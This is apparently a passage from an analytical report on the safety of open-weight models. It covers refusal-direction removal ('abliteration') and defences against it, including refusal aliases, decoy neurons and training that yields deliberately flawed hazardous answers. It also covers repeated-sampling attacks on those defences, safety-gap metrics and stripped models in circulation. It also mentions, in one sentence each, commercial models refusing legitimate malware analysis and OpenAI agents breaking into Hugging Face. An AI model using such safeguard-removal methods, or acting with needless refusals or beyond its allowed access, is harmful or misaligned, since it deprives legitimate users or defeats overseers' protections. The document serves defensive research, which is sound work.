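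The supervisor still believes that open models without refusals would have been available anyway, and that the finding mattered more for research than for misuse. That is plausible for popular models, but less convincing for the many smaller models that nobody might have bothered to fine-tune. Attackers could already remove refusals, but the finding made it easier, and more of them seem to have done it as a result.

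They also needed very little understanding. Arditi and colleagues said in the post that they did not know how a model computes the direction from a request, or how it turns the direction into a refusal. Removing refusals requires neither piece of knowledge, but a developer may need both to make refusals sturdier. An attacker may not even need to identify the direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that newer open-weight models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusals than their predecessors, including with a method that uses no identified direction.

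### Making the refusal direction harder to find

Defenders have also used the finding. ReFAT and ART simulate removing the refusal direction during training, and two newer defences interfere with attackers' attempts to measure it.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, weakens the signal that the attacker is trying to measure. The method edits matrices that write to the residual stream so that they replace the refusal signal with a short random vector, the alias. In its simplest form, with one refusal direction $r$ and one alias $a$, an output $y$ becomes

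$$y' = y + (r^\top y)(a - r)$$

If $r$ is (1, 0) and $a$ is (0, 0.1), an output of (5, 2) becomes (0, 2.5). The signal of 5 along the refusal direction becomes a signal of 0.5 along a different direction, added to the 2 already there. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal, so the model should refuse as before.

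A faint signal is harder to measure accurately. If harmless requests produce no signal, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in this example falls from 5 to 0.5. A sideways error of 0.5 would tilt the measured direction by about six degrees when the gap is 5, but by 45 degrees when the gap is 0.5. An attacker who averaged over more requests would reduce the error and might still find the direction.

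Truong measured the results with a refusal score, which is higher the more strongly a model tends to refuse. After an attack on the refusal direction, aliases raised Llama 3 8B's score from 5.69 to 7.85, compared with 10.03 for the original model before any attack. They raised Gemma 2 9B's score much more, from −16.01 to −1.31, but the attack still partly succeeded. Gemma's general ability also fell sharply, with accuracy on school mathematics dropping from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one kind of attack, and says that repeated searches or more sophisticated ways of extracting the signal might get past the aliases.

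Muhamed and colleagues take the opposite approach and add a second, much stronger signal for attackers to find. They take over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When a request produces a refusal signal of strength $a$, each neuron writes a decoy:

$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\, \sigma(\beta a)\; u$$

The decoy direction $u$ is at right angles to the refusal direction. The numbers $s$ and $\beta$ set the decoy's strength, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, which keeps the decoy small when $a$ is negative. The decoy grows much faster than the refusal signal because $a$ is squared. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful request was at 6.2 along the refusal direction and the average harmless one at 1.2. With $s = \beta = 1$, and ignoring a rescaling step in real models, their decoys would be about 38.4 and 1.1. An attacker would then measure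 a gap of 5 along the refusal direction and 37 along the decoy, so the measured direction would be about 82 degrees away from the refusal direction.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attacker's measured direction can overlap with the real one when the decoy is strong enough. The proof covers only the geometry, so experiments have to check the further assumption that refusals keep working when the overlap is small.

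After the standard attack, Llama 3 8B answered 1.8% of harmful requests with the defence and 85.1% without it. With the defence, the rate was at most 8% on five other model families. One run of the method took about two minutes on a single graphics card. The decoys needed careful design, since random ones left the rate at 72.3%.

The protection weakened a great deal when Muhamed and colleagues let attackers repeat the measurement up to eight times on the model they had already attacked. The success rate rose to as much as 65% against a version with more varied decoys, which was intended to withstand repeated measurement. Defences that require training did no better as a group, with worst cases of 58%, 60% and 75%. Muhamed and colleagues also tried 14 other ways of editing the weights. Three of these, which changed the activations in a simple linear way, failed between 68% and 92% of the time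 once attackers measured the defended model afresh.

An automated attack that edits the weights directly succeeded 18% of the time against the decoys, but 1.3% of the time against the best trained defence. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal across many parameters, whereas a direct edit is easier to find and therefore to target. If so, understanding a mechanism has a drawback for defenders, because it lets them make small, precise edits, which are easier to attack. This weakness would come from the edit's compactness, so a poorly understood edit of the same size and shape should have it too.

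### Fool's Gold

In *Fool's Gold*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals, so he trains the model to give unreliable answers to hazardous questions once the refusals are gone. The released model should still refuse those questions and behave normally otherwise. An attacker who removes the refusals gets fluent, confident answers, many of which contain a critical mistake, with no sign of which ones are wrong.

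To create the training examples, Russinovich removed the refusals from the original model, collected its answers to hazardous questions, and had the model rewrite each one with a single critical detail changed. The first stage of training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_{\mathcal{A}(\theta)}(d \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta}(\rho \mid x)\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta_0}\right)\right]$$

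Here $\pi_\theta(\rho \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $\rho$ to the request $x$, and $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ is the same model under a simulated attack that removes the refusal direction. The first term makes the attacked model likely to give the false answer $d$. The second makes the released model likely to give its usual refusal $\rho$. The third keeps the released model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model $\theta_0$. All three terms adjust the same weights. The program remeasures the refusal direction every 100 steps because training may move it.

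After this stage, the attacked model still gave many usable answers. In a second stage of up to eight rounds, Russinovich attacked the latest version, sampled 16 answers to each training question, and trained the model to prefer answers that an AI judge considered fatally flawed over those the judge considered usable. The second stage alone was also not enough. On Qwen3 14B, it produced flawed answers only 4.7% of the time, well below the 20% bar Russinovich had set for that test.

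Russinovich ran a harmless experiment to test whether simulating the attack ties a behaviour to the attacked state. Qwen3 14B was trained to begin its answers to certain prompts with a fixed marker word. One version learned the marker with the simulated attack switched on, and the other learned it normally. Everything else was the same, including the terms that protect refusals and harmless behaviour. The table shows the average probability of the marker on 101 new prompts, over three training runs.

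| | Before an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under a simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Trained normally | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The attack switched the marker on in one version and off in the other. The two versions differed only in the state of the model during marker training, so this result is strong evidence that the simulation causes the effect. The result doesn't prove that false answers work the same way, because repeating one word is much easier than giving convincing wrong answers to new questions.

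The main test covered eight models. Russinovich ran a new attack on each one after training and checked that the attack had removed its refusals. The AI judge then counted how many answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail.

| | Flawed answers, undefended and attacked | Flawed answers, defended and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 7% | 65% |
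| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 10% | 51% |

Seven of the eight met the criterion Russinovich had set in advance, which required at least 40% of answers to be flawed. The numbers depend heavily on the judge. An expert who checked a sample without knowing the judge's verdicts was stricter about answers the judge had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated improvements.

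### When false answers stop protecting

An attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Using 64 answers per question, Russinovich could piece together a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of questions on Qwen3 14B, 25% on Gemma 4 and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. These rates come from only 24 questions per model, but the differences between models are large and probably depend on how the false details are distributed. The correct detail is the most common one if a model makes a different mistake each time, but if it repeats the same mistake, comparing answers can make the attacker more confident in something false. In a larger test of Qwen3 14B with 74 questions, an attacker who trusted only clear majorities would have accepted 15 procedures, ten of them with a false critical detail.

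Outside information weakens the defence further. When Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3 14B on another model's answers to hazardous questions, flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. An undefended model given the same training got essentially the same share of critical details right, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the new material. Fine-tuning on harmless material also reduced flawed answers, to 42%, but the answers became vaguer and the share of correct details did not recover. This is unusual, since harmless fine-tuning restored knowledge or harmful behaviour in models with many of the other safeguards researchers have tested.

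The defence does nothing against a jailbreak prompt, because a jailbreak doesn't change the weights. It also fails completely if an undefended version of the model is public, since an attacker can strip that version's refusals and get reliable answers. All eight models in the experiment have public originals, which Russinovich treated as secret for the test. Truong's aliases also can't protect a model whose original is public, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the original. They suggest that hosting sites could add decoys to models before distributing them, but this would achieve little if the original were available elsewhere.

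False answers can also hurt people who never attacked the model, such as someone who downloads a stripped copy without knowing about the defence and trusts its answers. Mistakes can also make a procedure more dangerous. In one audit, they made 6.9% of the defended models' answers potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. In gpt-oss-20b, the defence also affected the unstripped version, which gave specific wrong answers to harmless questions about laboratory protocols four to five percentage points more often. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says that safe deployment would need stronger checks on the false answers.

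Fool's Gold required a good understanding of the attack but almost no understanding of how the model produces its answers. Nobody has explained how the training makes the model behave differently once its refusals are gone. Russinovich searched for a direction whose removal would stop the false answers, and found none that worked much better than a random one. By the standards used for layer swaps, this is an opaque modification, and its opacity doesn't seem to have made it easier to undo. The refusal-direction research gave defenders the ability to simulate an attack during training.

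### What researchers publish and what they hold back

Barez and colleagues regard interpretability research as inherently dual-use. They advise researchers to weigh the harm that a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour could do, and not to publish it if the harm is too great. They also recommend fixing a weakness with the model's developer before describing it publicly. But they oppose restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets others check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

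The advice to fix weaknesses first fits hosted models better than open ones, because a fix does little for copies already in circulation. Researchers' warnings could help developers more if they came before a model's release, when developers could still choose a different safeguard.

Researchers mostly decide for themselves what to release. Muhamed and colleagues published their defence and the code for testing it, but no stripped models. Their repeated measurement is a stronger attack than the standard one, but they argue that it follows naturally from public methods and helps defenders more than attackers. Russinovich released the training and evaluation code but withheld the false answers, the models and the details of non-public attacks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of how to test claims about a model's internal parts, limits its risk by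 reporting only overall results on simple tasks. *Dissecting the Black Box* concludes that the benefits of transparency outweigh the risk of misuse.

All these researchers chose to publish, which is unsurprising because there would usually be no paper to read if they hadn't. Their reasons resemble those that Arditi and colleagues gave in 2024, when they correctly judged that attackers already had other methods but underestimated how widely an easier one would spread. Researchers could improve on this by estimating how much easier a finding makes an attack and how many more people could then carry it out.

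### Weighing the gains

The refusal direction has probably helped attackers more than defenders so far. Attackers have used it to make thousands of downloadable models, while the defences it inspired either weaken against an attacker who adapts or work only under narrow conditions. Defenders had almost nothing to gain for models that were already public in 2024, because they couldn't add a new safeguard to copies that other people held.

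Withholding the edit might have kept it from attackers only briefly. Arditi and colleagues credited earlier research that had already extracted directions for harmfulness and refusal, so another group could well have found the same edit soon afterwards. Withholding it would also have delayed the defences that simulate it, and left developers overestimating how well refusal training protects an open model.

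No one appears to have directly measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from understanding a safeguard. Researchers could explain a safeguard to some teams of attackers and defenders but not to others. They could then compare how much easier the explanation makes that safeguard to remove with how much harder it makes the defenders' next safeguard to remove.

Whether attackers gain more than defenders may also depend on what is being explained. A refusal mechanism is still in the published weights after someone explains it, so the explanation shows attackers which part of the model to target. Research on how models look up facts helps developers choose which weights to change when they want to remove knowledge. To the extent that the removal succeeds, attackers who read the same research learn only where the knowledge was stored before.

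## Can an unexplained safeguard be worse than none once weights are public?

The worry about unexplained safeguards resembles an old argument about secrecy in computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, which is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Modern ciphers follow this advice. Their algorithms are public, and users keep only a key secret, which they can change if it leaks.

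A safeguard in published weights has no such key. Anyone with the file has every number the model uses to refuse a request.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, and they don't object to secrecy as one layer of protection among several. They object to making it the main protection, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw, secrecy can give the owner a false sense of security, and fewer outsiders can spot the flaw and report it.

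In October 2026, Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned part of this argument into a mathematical model. In the simplest version, two people look for flaws and can choose between two systems. The open system costs nothing to examine, and the closed one costs $k$. A good searcher reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while a bad one exploits it. Both kinds are equally skilled on average, but bad searchers gain more from a discovery. If several people examine the same system, the chance that person $i$ finds the flaw first is

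$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is that person's skill and $w$ is a weight that increases with skill. A searcher who values the discovery at $V$ will choose the closed system if the better odds there are worth the cost:

$$V\,(p_{\text{closed}} - p_{\text{open}}) > k$$

Suppose $k$ is 3, and a searcher has a 95% chance of being first in the closed system, where there is little competition, and a 55% chance in the open one. A bad searcher who would gain 10 from the flaw expects an extra 4 from the closed system, which is more than $k$, and chooses it. A good searcher who would gain 4 expects an extra 1.6, which is less than $k$, and stays in the open system. The closed system therefore attracts a larger share of bad searchers.

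Park and Park prove that a person who finds a flaw is more likely to be bad if the system is closed. The two-person version requires $k$ to be at most half of what a bad searcher would gain, since otherwise nobody may search the closed system. Closed systems are also more likely to be attacked overall if there are enough searchers and very large gains are more common among bad ones. The proof assumes that at least some good searchers can examine the open system for free.

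Published weights are already open in this sense, so a developer can keep closed only its own account of how it built the safeguard. But the theoretical model also assumes that a good searcher's discovery leads to a fix. A developer can fix only the next version of an open-weight model, while every existing copy keeps the flaw. The argument for openness is therefore strongest before release. Park and Park, discussing the growing backlog of unfixed software bugs, suggest that good searchers may gain less from reporting flaws when fixes become less likely. The same could be true of open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

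### When hiding does help

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a draft from 2001, Swire asks when secrecy works. The main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best if attackers get only one attempt and cannot learn from it or tell others about it. It also makes more sense if openness would not improve the defence.

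Published weights fail the first three conditions almost completely. A downloader can attack the model on a private computer as many times as they like, study what happened, and start again from the original file. Swire describes a similar problem with traps in packaged software, where a hacker with many copies won't mind if a few freeze. Defences like SEAM, which damages a model when someone trains it on harmful material, have this weakness because the attacker loses only one copy and some computing time. Attackers also share their methods and the finished models.

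Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which a trespasser can pass many times without noticing. The false answers in Fool's Gold are more like the camera, because nothing in an answer shows that it is wrong. Such a defence is more likely to survive repeated attempts, although attackers can still learn something by comparing many answers or checking them against another source.

The condition about improvement holds only partly for published weights, because explaining a flaw can improve only the next model. Swire also suggests changing a defence regularly, as people do with passwords, so that repeated attacks become first attempts again, but a developer cannot change weights that someone has already downloaded.

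### Secret is different from unexplained

A developer that keeps a safeguard's mechanism secret has an advantage over outsiders until someone works it out, but it has no such advantage if it doesn't understand the safeguard itself. Outsiders have the same weights and can study them for as long as they like. They may even understand the safeguard first, as happened with the refusal direction in chat models that were already public.

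Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard should still work when attackers know everything the developer knows. An unexplained safeguard can meet this standard. Data filtering does better by it than ordinary refusals, although it is less well understood. A developer could test a layer swap the same way by telling testers which layers it replaced and where the new ones came from, then asking them to undo the swap.

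Cryptographers also rely on this kind of trial. According to Swire, they treated the fact that the widely used RSA cipher had survived years of vigorous public attack as a crucial sign that it was secure. Surviving such attacks could also justify some trust in an unexplained safeguard, but the attacks would need to happen before the weights were public.

### What would make a safeguard a liability

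A safeguard is a liability if publishing a model with it causes more harm than publishing the same model without it. If $H$ is the expected harm from a release, the difference is

$$L = H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}$$

and the safeguard is a liability when $L$ is above zero.

Suppose a model without the safeguard would cause 100 units of harm, 60 from people who use it as released and 40 from people who would strip out any safeguard. If the safeguard halves the harm from the first group and has no effect on the second, the total falls to 70, and $L$ is −30. The safeguard prevents harm even though it doesn't stop anyone who tries to remove it, and it would become a liability only if it caused more than 30 units of new harm in some other way.

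This calculation assumes that the developer will publish the model either way. If the safeguard affects that decision, the probability of release, $P$, matters too, and the comparison becomes

$$P_{\text{with}}\,H_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}\,H_{\text{without}}$$

If the developer has a 50% chance of publishing the unprotected model and a 90% chance of publishing the protected one, the expected harm rises from 50 to 63. The safeguard makes the model safer but increases expected harm because the developer is more likely to publish it. A full comparison would also count the benefits of publishing, which could outweigh the added harm.

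### False assurance

There is good evidence that developers have relied on the wrong tests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed what three leading developers of open-weight models had disclosed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short evaluation, apparently run with safeguards in place, in which the model rarely complied with harmful requests. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. Thinking Machines, by contrast, tested tampered versions of Inkling.

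These disclosures don't show that any developer published a model it would otherwise have held back. Showing that would require evidence about the decision to publish, such as internal records or a release rule that depended on the misleading score.

The claim that lack of understanding makes overconfidence worse is also conjecture. Developers who know they can't explain a safeguard may be more cautious, and a convincing but wrong explanation could be more dangerous than none. For example, causal tracing seemed to show where to edit a model but turned out to be a poor guide.

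In at least one recent case, false assurance probably made little difference. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can write working attacks on software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that doesn't publish its own models' weights, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a developer willing to publish a model with such weak safeguards might well have published it with none.

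### Failures the developer cannot predict or diagnose

An unexplained change can make a model worse in ways its developer did not expect. Shin and Hwang's whole-layer swap made the Swahili version of Qwen slightly less safe by both judges' ratings. If that difference is real, the swap was a very small liability for Swahili speakers. Fool's Gold made gpt-oss-20b give wrong answers to harmless laboratory questions slightly more often, even when nobody had tampered with the model.

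In both cases the researchers found the problem by testing the model, so developers can catch such failures without an explanation if they happen to test for them. With an explanation, they might know what to test. Shin and Hwang could see afterwards that their safety expert had learned little about refusing requests in Swahili. Had they known this beforehand, they would have had a good reason to test that language first.

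A company that hosts its own model can respond to a failure it doesn't understand by restoring the previous version. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies already released, so an undiagnosed failure could last much longer. Diagnosing the failure after release would not repair those copies either, so understanding a safeguard is most useful before the weights are released.

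Unexplained changes may fail unexpectedly more often than better understood ones, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by applying both kinds of change to the same model, matched for size and for effect on harmful answers, and comparing their side effects across many languages and ordinary tasks.

### A difference that shows attackers where to look

Swire observes that a software company can hardly tell thousands or millions of people how to fix a security flaw without attackers also learning about it. A developer who publishes a model and later publishes a safer version has a similar problem, because the first version stays in circulation and anyone can compare the two to see what the developer changed.

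Using such a comparison, Deng and colleagues' software could usually identify the concepts a developer had erased from an image model. Whether this leads to more harm is conjecture. People who have the earlier version already have the dangerous ability and can often use it just by asking. The comparison would help them only if they didn't know what the model could do, or which of its abilities the developer considered most dangerous. A better explanation wouldn't protect the developer, because the comparison works whether or not the change is explained.

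### Who a removable safeguard still protects

People who run a model unmodified get the full benefit of its safeguards. They are less likely to come across harmful material by accident, and someone who asks for dangerous help on impulse may give up after a refusal. A company that builds a product on the model also starts with a safer model, but needs to test it again after any fine-tuning.

Some people who want to misuse a model lack the skill to remove its safeguards. Network security experts whom Swire interviewed suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script written by someone else and may not know how to continue if one step fails. Swire concludes that obscurity has a practical but limited benefit against such people. A safeguard that takes some effort to remove could have the same benefit.

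Safeguards also cause harm, which counts towards $H_{\text{with}}$. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the site's staff wanted help investigating the attack. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model. A safeguard that blocks legitimate work can hinder defenders and give people a reason to look for a copy without safeguards. A method that causes few false refusals, such as SPECTRA, reduces this harm.

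### Measuring what a safeguard was hiding

To find out what removing a safeguard exposes, researchers can test a model before and after stripping it. The toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues built does this by combining two measurements:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject that the model gets right. The questions are harmless, and the toolkit takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse doesn't affect the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Their product, $E$, is a rough estimate of how much dangerous help someone could get from the model.

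Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to five Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% without safeguards, $E$ would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

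This growth did not appear in the released models. The larger models knew more but had also become better at refusing, so $E$ stayed below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the model complied more readily than the others. A developer who tested only the released models could conclude that the largest was no more dangerous than the smallest. Qwen2.5 showed the same widening gap. However, Dombrowski and colleagues tested only these two families, and none of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

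The levels of $E$ are less reliable than the trend. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, so a model with no knowledge of the subject that answered 95% of requests would score 0.24. Subtracting that 25% from accuracy would reduce the scores in the example to 0.29 and 0.57 and make the growth with size look steeper. A model may also know the answers to multiple-choice questions without being able to give useful instructions.

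Removing safeguards can also damage a model. Doing so by fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the refusal direction caused almost no loss. This difference did not appear in multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who relied on that measure alone could misjudge how useful a model would be without its safeguards.

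A large safety gap does not mean that the safeguard is a liability. The following invented scores show why.

| | $E$ as released | $E$ after tampering | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| With safeguard A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| With safeguard B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Safeguard A nearly doubles the gap, but only by making the released model safer. Someone who tampers with it gets nothing they couldn't have got from the original. Safeguard B could be a liability, because the tampered model is more dangerous than it would have been without the safeguard. Whether it is one depends on how many people tamper with the model and how much harm the safeguard prevents among everyone else.

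To tell these cases apart, a developer has to tamper with the original model too. The Llama 3 study compared the released models only with stripped versions of themselves, so it shows how much danger the safeguards were hiding but not whether they added any.

### Stripped models in circulation

The protection against unskilled misusers is much weaker when they can download a model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026. That count relies on tags that advertise the removal of safeguards, and it does not show how many of the models are near-duplicates, how well the removal worked, or how many people use them. Casper's count is close, at about 7,000, but the two counts did not cover the same things, so it is hard to say whether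 the number is rising or falling.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The ban does not necessarily cover a stripped model, since its creator may have had another purpose. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November, and the company did not explain why it had removed only that one.

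Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone goes further. The developer of a popular removal tool replied that stripping only makes a model answer questions and doesn't mean anyone will misuse it. Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

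There is also a commercial market for models with their refusals removed. In September, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported that a start-up had launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, apparently for developers frustrated by the caution of mainstream models. The company says its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

How much harm these models cause is unclear. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Fasano and colleagues in which GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its safeguards were gone, complied with every harmful request in a separate set. But Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is weak reassurance, because attackers rarely reveal which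 model they used and a month is a short time.

### What a developer can do before release

A developer can prevent most false assurance by deciding whether to publish based on how dangerous the model is without its safeguard. If that model would be too dangerous to publish, so is the protected version, unless there is good evidence that removing the safeguard would be difficult and expensive. The tests should go beyond the two removal methods in Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit. Like *TamperBench*, they should include many kinds of tampering and count the worst result.

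Developers mostly decide which safeguards to build into open models. In September 2026, 商傳媒 reported that the US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks did not cover open models, and that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders time to find flaws while the developer can still fix them. Casper and colleagues recommend offering partial access first, watching for unexpected uses, and changing the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. During this period, a good searcher's report can lead to a fix for everyone, as Park and Park assume in their model. Security researchers already follow a similar practice for software, reporting a flaw privately and waiting for a repair before describing it in public.

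People using a hosted model can try prompts, and perhaps fine-tuning, but they cannot edit its weights directly. A few trusted testers therefore need the weights, which creates some risk of a leak.

Staged access can also give defenders a head start. Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, could write sophisticated attacks on software. Anthropic first gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Within five months of Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly capable. The time a developer gains by waiting depends partly on what its competitors release.

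Finally, a developer can state what it does not understand. Hall and colleagues argue that saying what a system does not protect against is as important as saying what it does. For a layer swap, the developer could publish which layers it replaced, where the new ones came from, which kinds of tampering it tried and how many resources each took. It could also report that harmful answers fell sharply in Korean but not in Swahili, and that it doesn't know why the change works. People adapting the model would then know which tests to repeat after fine-tuning. If this information would make the safeguard much easier to remove, the safeguard was relying on secrecy, and the developer should not count on it once the weights are public.
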